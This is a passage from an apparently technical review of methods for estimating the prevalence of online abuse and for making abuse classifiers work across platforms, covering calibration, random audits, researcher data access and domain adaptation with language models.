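In the earlier example of "you're unbelievable", the odds that the comment is abusive are 10 to 1 in a dataset that is half abusive. They fall to 10 to 99, or a probability of about 9%, on a forum where 1% of posts are abusive.

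### Which assumption to choose

*Calibrate-Extrapolate* (Wu and Resnick, 2024) tested what happens when a team chooses the wrong assumption. The method starts with a calibration sample, a set of posts with both human labels and classifier scores. Because a score of 0.8 doesn't necessarily mean that 80% of such posts are abusive, the team uses the sample to draw a calibration curve, which shows the share of posts at each score that are abusive.

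The team can oversample posts with rare scores because this doesn't change the share of abusive posts at any given score. It then multiplies each point on the curve by the share of all posts with that score. This is the same kind of weighting used for the Vine sessions, but with scores instead of profanity.

In one simulated dataset, 20% of the items were positive. Adding up the raw scores as if they were probabilities gave an estimate of 39.7%, while the calibrated scores gave 20.4%.

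Wu and Resnick then used the calibrated results to estimate the prevalence in a second dataset without any labels. One method assumed label shift, so that the scores of positive items kept the same distribution, as did those of negative items. The other assumed that the calibration curve stayed the same. They tried both on data that they had simulated under each assumption, with a strong and a weak classifier:

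| What stays the same | Classifier | True prevalence | Estimate assuming label shift | Estimate assuming same curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within each class | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Scores within each class | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

With the right assumption, the estimate is good even if the classifier is weak. A wrong assumption causes a tolerable error when the classifier is strong but a very large one when it is weak. In the last row, a third of the items are positive, but the label-shift method estimates that nearly all of them are.

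A stable calibration curve is also a stronger assumption than covariate shift. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.5 both to a polite sneer, which is usually abusive, and to a friendly curse, which usually isn't. If friendly curses are more common on the target platform, a smaller share of posts with a score of 0.5 will be abusive there, even if people judge each text the same way on both platforms.

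Wu and Resnick think the stable curve is often the better assumption for social media, because the words of a post cause readers to see it as toxic. They recommend checking the assumption by repeating the estimate with a second, independent classifier. The assumption is more plausible if both classifiers give similar results.

### Toxic comments on three platforms

Wu and Resnick also applied both methods to Reddit, Twitter and YouTube comments on news stories. They had crowd workers label about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021, and used Perspective's scores to estimate the prevalence of toxic comments in each week of 2022. Their main estimates were 7.75% for Reddit, 9.39% for Twitter and 12.93% for YouTube.

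The calibration curves differed between platforms. A YouTube comment with a Perspective score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic than a comment with the same score on Reddit or Twitter. A team that labelled only Reddit comments and applied the resulting curve to YouTube would have underestimated toxicity there.

The choice of assumption affected the estimates far more than sampling error did. In late 2022, Twitter appeared more toxic than Reddit assuming a stable calibration curve, but less toxic assuming label shift, so the data don't show which platform was worse.

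Perspective changed in May 2022 and began giving many comments much lower scores. Wu and Resnick drew a new curve for the new version using the same labelled comments. The stable-curve estimates moved only slightly, while the label-shift estimates dropped sharply. They count this in favour of the stable curve, since toxicity probably didn't fall suddenly on all three platforms. This is fair evidence, but the stable-curve method also dampens real changes. If the curve runs from 20% to 60%, no estimate can fall outside that range, even if the true prevalence does.

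The figures also cover busy discussions rather than whole platforms. The stories came from the links with the most engagement on Facebook and Twitter, and each needed at least ten comments on all three platforms.

### Combining a classifier with a random sample

Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of labels from the target, but assumes nothing about how good the classifier is. It starts with the classifier's predictions for every post and adds the average error in the labelled sample:

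estimate = average prediction over all posts + average of (label − prediction) over labelled posts

Predictions and labels are coded as 1 for abusive and 0 for harmless. If the classifier flags 6% of all posts, and in the random sample it flags 4.7 percentage points more than the labellers do, the estimated prevalence of abuse is 6 − 4.7 = 1.3%. An inaccurate classifier makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

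When abuse is rare, a classifier can do little to make a prevalence estimate more precise. Suppose prevalence is 1.3%, and a team has 10,000 random labels and predictions for millions of posts from the classifier with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 5%. Counting the abusive posts among the labels gives a margin of error of 0.22 percentage points. Prediction-powered inference doubles this to 0.44, because most of the flags are false alarms and add noise. Multiplying every prediction by a well-chosen factor, here about 0.18, reduces the margin to 0.21, only slightly better than counting the labels alone. This agrees with Wu and Resnick's advice that a classifier adds little if a team needs a single estimate and draws its labels at random.

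### When the definition of abuse changes

All of these methods can fail under concept shift, when the same text is abusive in one place and harmless in another. Suppose every insult on a forum for strangers is abusive and nothing else is, and a classifier trained on that forum flags only insults, without missing any. On a gaming server, 6% of posts contain an insult, but five in six of those are jokes between friends, so the true prevalence of abuse is 1%.

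| Method | Estimate for the server |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting with the forum's labels | 6% |
| The forum's calibration curve | 6% |
| Label-shift correction with the forum's error rates | 6% |
| Prediction-powered inference with the server's labels | 1% |

The first three methods agree because they all treat the forum's labels as correct for the server. A second classifier trained on the forum would probably also give 6%, so the check with two classifiers wouldn't reveal the mistake. Wu and Resnick also suggest collecting a second calibration sample from the target, which would reveal it.

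Prediction-powered inference gives the right answer only because people labelled posts from the server by the server's standards. If they had seen each post without the conversation, they might have labelled the jokes as abuse, and this estimate would also have been close to 6%. Old labels can cause the same problem on a single platform if the meaning of a phrase has since changed.

### Posts with no chance of selection

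Weighting cannot account for posts that had no chance of being sampled. The 6.2% estimate for Vine covers only sessions with at least 15 comments, because Rafiq discarded about 216,000 sessions with fewer comments before sampling. Prevalence in the full collection would be about 4% if none of the discarded sessions were bullying and 37% if all of them were. The labelled data cannot narrow this range, which also excludes private accounts.

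Deleted posts are often the most important gap in a sample. Wu and Resnick left out Reddit comments that users had deleted or moderators had removed. If those made up a hypothetical 10% of all comments, between 7% and 17% of Reddit comments could have been toxic, depending on how many of the missing ones were. The upper end is above the estimate for YouTube. A platform can therefore look less toxic because its moderators remove comments faster.

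A team can leave deleted posts out of its sample if it wants to know what readers see a day after posting, because its population is then the posts still visible at that point. To estimate how often people are attacked, it has to collect posts as they appear or get the deleted ones from the platform. Few platforms publish anything like Wikipedia's edit history, which preserves many deleted attacks.

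### A small random audit

The simplest way to fix a gap in coverage is to label a random sample of the posts that were left out. Suppose someone had labelled 300 of the discarded Vine sessions at random and found nine cases of bullying, or 3%. The estimate for the full collection would then be 5.1%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points, instead of a range of 4% to 37%. At the earlier price of 36 cents per item, the labelling would have cost about $108.

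If a team labels *n* random posts and finds no abuse, the prevalence is probably below 3/*n*, which is 1% for 300 posts.

To measure the prevalence on a whole platform to within a margin *e*, a team needs a random sample of about:

*n* = 1.96² × π(1 − π) / *e*²

For a margin of 20% of the prevalence itself, such as 0.2 points at a prevalence of 1%, this gives:

| Prevalence | Posts to label | Cost at 36 cents each |
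|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,825 | $660 |
| 1% | 9,508 | $3,420 |
| 0.3% | 31,917 | $11,490 |

Each sample would contain between 90 and 100 abusive posts. If a team can label only 1,500 posts and the prevalence is 1%, the margin of error would be about half a percentage point. That is too imprecise to track small changes, but precise enough to show that a reported prevalence of 10% is wrong.

Using a classifier to help choose which posts to label can reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose the classifier from the earlier example flags 6% of a million posts, and the team labels 1,000 of the flagged posts and 4,000 of the others. With the right weights, these 5,000 labels give a margin of error of about 0.2 percentage points at a prevalence of 1.3%. A simple random sample would need about 11,400 labels to match this. Abuse that the classifier misses can still enter the sample because unflagged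 posts also have a known chance of selection.

The same audit measures precision and recall. Precision is easy to estimate from 1,000 flagged posts. Recall is harder because the 4,000 unflagged posts would contain only about 11 abusive ones, so the margin of error would be roughly ten percentage points. Most of a team's extra labels should therefore go to unflagged posts, even though labellers will find almost no abuse in them.

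### Who can draw a random sample in late 2026

An audit requires access to random posts, which has become harder to get. In 2023, the year after the HateDay tweets were posted, Twitter (now X) withdrew the free research API that let researchers' programs request posts. Meta closed its transparency tool, CrowdTangle, the following year, as Boutopoulou (2026) notes in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research Online*.

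Anyone can still draw random comments from Wikipedia's public edit history. It isn't clear that any large commercial platform lets outside researchers randomly sample all its public posts.

The main legal route to platform data is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms that reach about 10% of the EU's population each month to give researchers access. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, reports that the European Commission added Reddit and Roblox to the list in August 2026.

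Under Article 40 of the act, researchers apply directly to the platform for public data and to a national regulator for data that isn't public. The regulator decides whether to approve them as "vetted" researchers. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, oversees most of the platforms. In *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, it tells researchers to consider first whether public data would meet their needs.

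Access to public data works unevenly. Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine*, summarises a September talk in which Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS said that platforms interpret "public" differently and that their application procedures vary widely. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) mentions a fine against X and commitments from AliExpress as part of its enforcement of public data access.

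Even when a platform grants access, researchers may not get a random sample. If its tool returns only posts that match a search, everyone who uses it gets a keyword sample. If it shows the most popular matches first, the sample may also exclude posts below some level of engagement.

Brandstätter (2026) reports in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that the vetted route opened in October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026. Bruns reports that they had approved none as of Weller's talk in mid-September.

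This route could still be the most valuable for research on harassment. A vetted researcher might be able to request a random sample that includes posts removed by moderators, and weighting can't recover those posts. Weller lists records of content that platforms have flagged as problematic among the data they probably hold. But the research must concern systemic risks to the EU, and a team has to apply separately for each platform, so a study comparing two platforms would need two approvals.

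### Perspective as a shared measuring tool

Comparing prevalence across years or platforms also requires a classifier that doesn't change. For much of the past decade, researchers used Perspective for this. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it, including 50 that used it to measure online discussion. According to *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw is closing the service. It stopped accepting new usage requests after February and won't help users move to another tool.

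Perspective was never a fixed standard, because Jigsaw retrained it without numbering the versions. Hartmann and colleagues cite a case in which researchers used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing language models, and the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Jigsaw also adjusted the scores using a dataset that was half toxic, so a score doesn't show how likely a comment is to be toxic on a real platform. This is one reason adding up raw scores overestimates prevalence.

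There is no obvious replacement. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that every available classifier lacks either fixed, citable versions or clear documentation of what it measures and where it stops working. For example, OpenAI's moderation service uses one name for its latest model, and the model behind that name can change.

An archive released to preserve some of the record contains Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use it to compare a new classifier with Perspective on old texts, but it has no scores for new posts. It also lists record numbers instead of the texts, and some of the original posts may no longer be available.

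A team that has tracked toxicity with Perspective can continue its series if it kept the texts and human labels from its calibration sample. It can score those texts with a new classifier and draw a new calibration curve, as Wu and Resnick did when Perspective changed in 2022. If it kept only the scores, it will have to label a new sample, and it won't be able to tell whether a change at the end of 2026 came from the platform or from the new classifier.

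## Training classifiers that work on more than one platform

Weighting and random audits show how well a classifier works on a target platform, but they don't improve it. Domain adaptation aims to improve it using posts from that platform, labelled or unlabelled. Domain generalisation has the same aim but uses no posts from the target, so the classifier has to work on platforms its makers have never sampled.

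A forum with an archive of its own posts can use domain adaptation. A company that sells one classifier to many customers may need domain generalisation, because it doesn't know what its next customer's posts will look like. In both cases, researchers should compare the method with a simple baseline trained on the same labels, since a better score may otherwise just come from extra data.

### Pooling datasets and copying features

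The simplest baseline is to pool several datasets, reduce their labels to abusive and not abusive, and train one classifier on all the posts. This assumes that the datasets' definitions of abuse are compatible and that the new platform will resemble the pooled data.

Large datasets dominate a pool. Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2022), in *Cross-Platform and Cross-Domain Abusive Language Detection with Supervised Contrastive Learning*, used 132,815 Wikipedia comments, 132,815 tweets and 3,222 posts from Facebook and YouTube. In a plain pool, only 1.2% of the training posts would come from the smallest set. Temperature sampling reduces the imbalance. If dataset *i* has *n_i* posts and *T* is the temperature, the chance of drawing a training post from that dataset is:

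*q_i* = *n_i*^(1/*T*) / Σ *n_j*^(1/*T*)

With *T* = 1 this is plain pooling. With *T* = 5, the smallest of the three sets would supply about 19% of the training posts. *The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* used *T* = 5 to balance languages rather than platforms. Macro-F1 on the new tweets was higher than with plain pooling by 1.4 points in English, 6.7 in French and 3.0 in Arabic, although each figure comes from a single training run.

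Pooling still gives a word-count model only one weight per word. Feature copying, which Hal Daumé published in 2007, lets a word mean different things on different platforms. It needs some labelled target posts. Each word becomes three features: a shared copy, a source copy and a target copy. A source post fills in the first two and a target post fills in the first and third:

| Word and post | Shared copy | Wikipedia copy | Twitter copy |
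|---|---|---|---|
| "vandal" in a Wikipedia comment | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "vandal" in a tweet | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The model learns a weight for each copy. If "vandal" has a weight of 0.5 in the shared copy, −0.8 in the Wikipedia copy and 0.4 in the Twitter copy, its total weight is −0.3 on Wikipedia, where the word is routine, and 0.9 on Twitter. Training usually penalises large weights, so a word like "idiot" that works the same way on both platforms gets most of its weight from the shared copy. The method relies on most words working the same way on both platforms and on the team having enough target labels to learn the exceptions. Karan and Šnajder found that it usually beat training on the target's labels alone, especially when a large dataset supplemented a small one.

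Encoders don't have a fixed weight for each word, so teams that use them are more likely to train on the source platform and then continue training on the target platform.

### Making two platforms harder to tell apart

Yi and Zubiaga (2022), in *Cyberbullying detection across social media platforms via platform-aware adversarial encoding*, adapted a classifier using only unlabelled target posts. Their method, XP-CB, works like this:

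1. Train an encoder and a classifier on labelled source posts.
2. Copy some or all of the encoder's parameters into a second encoder, which will process target posts.
3. Train a discriminator, a small network that guesses which platform a post came from. At the same time, train the second encoder to make those guesses wrong.
4. Run the classifier from step 1 on the second encoder's output.

Training tended to stall when the two platforms were very different, such as Twitter and Wikipedia, so Yi and Zubiaga added a penalty that keeps the two encoders' outputs similar on posts from the source platform.

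They tested XP-CB on Formspring posts, Wikipedia comments and the Waseem and Hovy tweets, in all six pairings. These are the macro-F1 scores with BERT as the encoder:

| Trained on | Tested on | BERT trained on target | BERT trained on source | XP-CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formspring | Twitter | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Wikipedia | Twitter | 0.95 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Formspring | Wikipedia | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
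| Twitter | Wikipedia | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Twitter | Formspring | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Wikipedia | Formspring | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

Without adaptation, the average score fell by 30 points for BERT, 25 for RoBERTa and 67 for an older recurrent network by Agrawal and Awekar. The tests cover every pairing of training and test platforms, so these average drops are also average transfer losses. XP-CB improved the scores for all six pairs with both models, raising the average from 0.598 to 0.685 with BERT and from 0.625 to 0.693 with RoBERTa. This recovers a little under 30% of the loss in each case.

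The 67-point drop probably isn't comparable with the other two. The recurrent network trained on Formspring scored 0.03 on Twitter, but a program that flagged nothing would have a macro-F1 of about 0.40 on those tweets. The older figures are therefore more likely to be F1 for bullying alone than macro-F1.

The losses may also be overstated. Yi and Zubiaga repeated bullying posts three times "for a fair comparison" with Agrawal and Awekar's system, whose test tweets Arango and colleagues found duplicated in its training data. Yi and Zubiaga describe repeating only training data, but their BERT score of 0.95 on Twitter is well above the 0.876 that Swamy and colleagues got from BERT on the same tweets, as one would expect if some copies had reached the test set.

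XP-CB relies on the assumption that posts with similar encodings should get the same label. This leads to errors when prevalence differs between platforms. About 32% of the tweets and 8% of the Formspring posts are positive. If the encodings of the two platforms' posts became completely indistinguishable, a classifier that flagged 32% of tweets would also flag 32% of Formspring posts, and at least three-quarters of the Formspring flags would be wrong.

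Unlabelled posts also can't show that two datasets use different definitions of abuse. Yi and Zubiaga describe all three of their datasets as cyberbullying datasets, but the tweets are labelled for racism and sexism and the Wikipedia comments for personal attacks. They suggest that transfers involving Twitter went badly because tweets are short, but the difference in labels explains the result at least as well.

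### Methods that use no target posts

Khondaker and colleagues' method, SCL-Fish, is a form of domain generalisation designed to find changes to the model that help on several training platforms at once. In each round, a copy of the model takes a small training step on posts from the first platform, then the second, then the third. The original model then moves part of the way towards the updated copy. Changes that help on all the platforms add up, while changes that help on one and hurt on another tend to cancel out.

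The second half of the method is contrastive learning, which trains the encoder to give abusive posts similar representations, whatever platform they came from, and to make those representations different from those of harmless posts. Both halves rely on the assumption that whatever works across the training platforms will also work on a new one.

Khondaker and colleagues compared SCL-Fish with pooling, using the same training data. The table gives F1 for abuse on eight other datasets, with the score of a rule that flags everything added for reference:

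| Test set | Share abusive | Flag everything | Pooling | SCL-Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stormfront | 12.5% | 22.2 | 44.2 | 44.2 |
| Chatbot conversations | 15.0% | 26.1 | 66.3 | 67.7 |
| Reddit | 18.5% | 31.2 | 43.0 | 46.3 |
| Fox News | 28.5% | 44.4 | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Twitter and Facebook | 37.3% | 54.3 | 35.7 | 38.2 |
| YouTube and Reddit | 50.0% | 66.7 | 75.7 | 76.7 |
| HateCheck | 68.8% | 81.5 | 77.4 | 76.2 |
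| Gab | 95.9% | 97.9 | 95.3 | 95.8 |

SCL-Fish does better than pooling on six datasets, the same on one and worse on one. But its average lead is only 1.7 points, or 0.7 in macro-F1 (65.4 against 64.7), and on three datasets it does worse than flagging every post. The test is also slightly easier than the phrase "unseen platforms" suggests, because Stormfront served as the validation set and two of the other datasets include posts from platforms in the training data.

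In *PEACE*, Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues (2023) tried to make a classifier trained on one platform work on others. They argue that hate is negative in sentiment and aggressive wherever it appears, so a classifier should rely on those two cues. PEACE uses two existing RoBERTa models, one trained to recognise sentiment and one to recognise aggression, and leaves both unchanged. A small network combines the two models' attention to each word into a single weight for that word. A third RoBERTa model, which is trained to detect hate, multiplies its representation of each word by that weight.

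The researchers trained PEACE on each of five datasets and tested it on the other four. For each training dataset, its average macro-F1 was 3 to 6% higher than the baselines'. PEACE scored higher than the best of the four baselines for that pair of datasets in 16 of the 20 pairs, tied in one and scored lower in three. Its macro-F1 averaged about 0.70 across the 20 pairs, compared with 0.87 when it was trained and tested on the same dataset, so most of the loss from switching datasets remained.

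A plain RoBERTa without the sentiment and aggression cues is a fairer baseline, and it scored 5 to 13% lower in the transfers from Reddit and Gab. The comparison still isn't quite equal, because the models that produced those cues had already been trained on other labelled social media posts.

The cues are not universal enough to support the argument. Two friends trading insults are aggressive without being abusive, and a comment like "nobody asked" can be abusive even though it is barely aggressive. Sheth and colleagues found that PEACE made more errors on Facebook comments labelled offensive, which were often indirect, than on those calling for violence.

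XP-CB, SCL-Fish and PEACE all use encoders about the size of BERT. Recent work has mostly replaced their special training procedures with larger models, more labelled data, and text written or labelled by language models.

### Choosing and writing better examples

Changing the training posts can help without changing the training method, as with the removal of Wikipedia-specific topics. In active learning, a classifier scores unlabelled posts from the target platform, people label the ones it is least sure about or scores as most likely to be abusive, and the team retrains it and repeats the process. Tonneau and colleagues chose part of the NaijaHate training data this way. The method reduces the number of posts people need to label, but it rarely selects abusive posts that the classifier confidently scores as harmless.

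Adversarial data collection addresses this gap more directly. People write posts that the current classifier gets wrong, and the team adds them to the next round of training. The RoBERTa classifier LFTW was trained on four such rounds. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other classifiers on four hate speech benchmarks. LFTW's average F1 for hate was 75.2, higher than that of a RoBERTa trained on toxic comments (71.4) but lower than that of Cardiff-RoBERTa (78.5), which was trained on 13 existing hate speech datasets.

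This result shows that adversarial examples haven't made pooling obsolete, but not that writing them is worse than pooling. The amounts of training data differ, and some of the test posts may have been in Cardiff-RoBERTa's 13 datasets.

Another approach is to remove shortcuts from the training data, such as the link between football and sexism in the Waseem and Hovy tweets. In *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection*, Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues (2025) created about 364,000 synthetic posts in which each expression occurs equally often in every context, so a classifier can't use the context to predict an expression's label. Training on these posts together with real ones improved the detection of new combinations of familiar expressions in a test set of about 8,000 posts that people had checked. This test measures the weakness the data were designed to fix,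 so it is weaker evidence of how well a classifier would work on another platform.

### Labels and posts from language models

Language models can label far more text than people can. For *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection*, Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) collected web pages that looked like forum discussions, comments or similar content, without searching for hateful words. Four open models each estimated the probability that each of about 240,000 texts was hateful. A fifth program, trained on seven human-labelled datasets, learned how much weight to give each model's estimates and produced the final labels.

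The researchers then trained two language models on the human labels alone and on the human and synthetic labels together. The scores are macro-F1 on the pooled predictions for each group of tests:

| Model | Test sets | Human labels | Human and synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | All 16 | 54.8 | 65.4 |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | Nine not used in training | 48.2 | 60.3 |
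| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | All 16 | 76.1 | 76.7 |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters | Nine not used in training | 75.3 | 75.7 |

With the synthetic labels, the small model gains 10.6 points across all the tests and the large one gains 0.6. The labels seem to supply information that larger models already have. A team that can run the large model gets little benefit from them.

Before training BERT on hate speech, Dang and colleagues also trained it to fill in missing words in unlabelled web text. This raised the average from 71.6 to 73.1 when they pooled the seven human-labelled datasets, and from 81.5 to 82.1 when they pooled all 16. A forum could do the same with its own archive to adapt a classifier to its domain without labelling the archived posts.

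The web texts were close to a sample of ordinary posts, and the four models differed widely in how many they classed as hateful: 6.0% for Gemma, 2.4% for Qwen, 2.1% for Mistral and 0.2% for Llama. With the labels combined, the figure was 1.3%. The final scores come from the 16 benchmarks, so they don't show which model was most accurate on the web texts.

Language models can also write the training posts. Zhang and colleagues used eight of them to produce statements about 34 identity groups from the viewpoints of 2,285 invented speakers. Some were based on posts from the forum 4chan, and others came from a general collection of character descriptions. The researchers labeled a text "hate" if at least four of six automatic judges classified it as hate. They generated 791,283 texts and took a balanced training set of 67,452 from them.

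An encoder called DeBERTa, trained only on this set, had an average F1 of 77.5 on the four benchmarks. Further training on the set also raised the average for every existing classifier they tried. But one of the four benchmarks, HateBenchSet, consists of text by language models about the same 34 groups. Separating it from the three benchmarks written by people gives a different picture:

| Classifier | Gain on HateBenchSet | Average gain on human-written posts |
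|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | 11.4 | 2.0 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 9.0 | 0.7 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 8.4 | 0.0 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 4.4 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.5 | 7.7 |

For the four encoders, nearly all of the improvement is on machine-written text. Llama improves equally on human-written and machine-written text, but it had no prior hate speech training, so it had more to learn about the task.

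The variety of the training data mattered as well as its size. With 10,000 training texts about five groups, having eight models write them instead of one raised DeBERTa's average by about 4 points.

Generated training data may be most practical for covering new topics quickly. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 balanced examples about subjects such as vaccines, masks and the Capitol riot. Training on them raised Cardiff-RoBERTa's F1 on a benchmark of emerging hate from 61.1 to 72.7 and Llama's from 61.0 to 76.7. The best commercial model they prompted scored 69.8.

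### Do large language models remove the problem?

A prompted language model can classify posts on the target platform without any training posts from it. It can also take the platform's own definition of harassment from the prompt, which XP-CB and PEACE can't do. But it may still be inaccurate on that platform.

Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (August 2026) provide the best evidence on the size of the remaining loss. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, they turned 36 English datasets into about 650,000 questions and answers and used them to train Qwen3, a language model with 4 billion parameters. They tested it on 17 tasks from nine of the datasets. They then trained nine more versions, each without the training posts from one of those nine.

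The 17 tasks include finding the toxic words in a text and sorting sexist posts into fine categories, which are harder to learn from other datasets. Five tasks ask only whether a text is hateful, offensive or sexist, so the table shows their average separately:

| Training | 17 tasks | Five yes-or-no tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None, only prompted | 50.4 | 67.4 |
| All datasets except the tested one | 56.4 | 73.2 |
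| Only the tested dataset | 68.0 | 77.0 |
| All datasets | 70.3 | 78.2 |

Classifiers trained without the tested dataset score about 12 points lower across all the tasks than those trained on that dataset alone, and about 4 points lower on the yes-or-no tasks. The 4-point drop is small compared with those in the older grids. GPT5-mini, a stronger model, scored 74.6 on the same five tasks when prompted, without any special training.

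These figures measure how much performance drops on a new dataset, but that dataset may come from a platform already in the training data. When Edman and colleagues left out a set of tweets, the training data still included many other sets of tweets. Leaving out every dataset from one platform would be a harder test.

Differing definitions still caused large failures. HatEval, a dataset about hate against women and immigrants, counts a tweet as "targeted" only if it attacks an individual, while other datasets also count attacks on groups. On a HatEval task that includes this question, the model scored 80.0 when it was trained on HatEval's training data and 29.3 when it wasn't. Edman and colleagues left the datasets' definitions out of their prompts, partly because guidelines for many of the datasets were unavailable. Including the definitions might have prevented some of these errors.

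Prompted models also perform unevenly across benchmarks. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, Llama-3.1-70B had the highest average F1, at 81.1, ahead of every classifier trained on the synthetic data. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 87.5 on HateXplain, which has posts from Twitter and Gab, but 48.0 on a benchmark from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. The second benchmark has severity scores instead of yes-or-no labels, so part of the gap may depend on where the researchers set the cut-off. The researchers also removed posts that were offensive but not hateful from the tests, which excluded many of the harmless posts that are hardest to classify. This reduced the Davidson test set from about 25,000 tweets to 5,593.

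*Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) tested four models on memes from 4chan, X and Weibo. Qwen3-VL-8B had the highest accuracy and F1 on all three platforms. Gemini-3 was usually right when it flagged something but missed much of the hate on X and Weibo. So even a model that wasn't trained to detect hate on one particular platform can work much better on some platforms than others. Adding the post's text to the meme helped across platforms, which suggests that some errors come from missing context.

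Fine-tuning can make a classifier depend on the prompt design used in training. *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) trained models to detect offensive Danish using one of eleven prompt designs, then tested them with the other ten. Models trained to answer in a fixed format, such as multiple choice, failed almost completely on other formats. Designs that asked about a post's intent or effect transferred better. A moderation team could therefore lose much of a classifier's accuracy by rewriting the prompt, even on the same platform.

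Most of the benchmarks are public, and Edman and colleagues think the text of many test posts was very likely in the models' original training data. It is harder to know whether the labels were too. The researchers note that their prompted and trained models share the same base, so this contamination shouldn't explain the gain from training. But contamination could still hide part of the transfer loss. If Qwen3 had memorised a dataset's labels, that dataset wouldn't be new to it even when left out of the later training. A safer test would use posts written after the model's training ended, with labels that have never been online.

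Smaller classifiers also remain in use because they are cheaper to run. Zhang and colleagues' DeBERTa processed 520 texts a second on one graphics card, about 11 times as many as a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. One compromise is to have a small classifier flag suspicious posts for a large model to classify, but any abuse the small classifier misses never reaches the large model.

### A few hundred labels from the target

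The obvious alternative to all of these methods is to label some posts from the target platform. At the earlier price of 36 cents per item, labelling 500 posts would cost $180.

*The Cross-Domain Generalization Cost of Offensive Language Detection* measured the benefit of 500 labels, though for a new set of tweets rather than a new platform. Its classifier had learned from OLID, and the researchers continued its training on tweets from the new dataset:

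| New tweets | No new labels | 500 new labels | Pooled training with thousands of new labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.431 | 0.510 | 0.512–0.538 |
| French | 0.366 | 0.608 | 0.563–0.637 |
| Arabic | 0.254 | 0.684 | 0.650–0.680 |

On these tests, adding 500 labels worked about as well as adding the full training pools. When labels were scarce, continuing to train the OLID classifier also worked better than starting from an untrained one.

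The English gain of 8 points is similar to XP-CB's gain of 9 points from unlabelled posts and larger than SCL-Fish's gain of less than one point, but the tests are too different for a strict ranking. The English result is also less impressive than it looks, because flagging every tweet would score 0.47. With only 50 or 200 labels, the English classifiers often predicted the same label for everything.

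If one classifier has to serve both places, the team can reduce the loss in performance on the old data by mixing old examples into the new training data, a technique called experience replay. With the full pools of new tweets and 30% as many OLID tweets, the score on OLID fell only from 0.795 to 0.754.

A few labeled examples can be more useful if the classifier has already been trained on many kinds of abuse. Hangya and Fraser (2023), in *How to Solve Few-Shot Abusive Content Detection*, first trained a model on nine English datasets, keeping each dataset's own labels instead of merging them. They then adapted it using four examples of each target label. The targets included the forum Stormfront, although the nine datasets contained no forum posts. Training on the nine datasets first gave better results than using the few examples alone, and it helped most when there were fewest examples.

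### Gains on ordinary posts

The main objection to this evidence is that nearly all of it comes from enriched test sets. The share of abuse in Khondaker and colleagues' tests runs from 12.5% to 95.9%. Dang and colleagues gathered ordinary web text for training but still tested on benchmarks, one of which is 83% hateful. None of these papers on new training methods reports a test on posts drawn at random from a whole platform.

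A method could therefore improve transfer between keyword samples but barely improve detection across a whole platform. Suppose it raises recall from 0.7 to 0.9 on abuse that contains a listed word and leaves recall on other abuse at 0.3. Recall then rises by 20 points on a test set collected with the same word list, but by only about 5 points on a platform where 26% of abuse contains a listed word, as in AbuseEval. The method may also flag more harmless posts, and if only 1% of posts are abusive, a small increase in false alarms can cancel out the benefit.

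The few results on random samples favour local labels. On NaijaHate's random tweets, BERTweet trained on local labels did far better than Perspective or a prompted GPT-3.5. BERTweet's training tweets were enriched, so enriched training data can help on ordinary posts. GPT-3.5 is now very old, but the much stronger GPT-5.1 also had very low precision on later random samples from Tonneau and colleagues.

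These results also affect which 500 posts a team should label. If 1% of posts are abusive, a random sample would contain about five examples of abuse, far too few to train on. A sample of posts flagged by the earlier example classifier, which had 14% precision at that prevalence, would contain about 70 abusive posts and 430 harmless ones that were wrongly flagged. Adding some posts that moderators or users reported but the classifier didn't flag could supply examples of the abuse it misses.

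A direct comparison would test a pooled classifier, an adapted one, a prompted language model and a classifier trained on 500 local labels on the same random sample from the target platform. If 1% of posts are abusive, labeling a test sample with 100 abusive posts would cost roughly $3,600, or 20 times the cost of the 500 training labels. This may be why researchers so rarely make the comparison.
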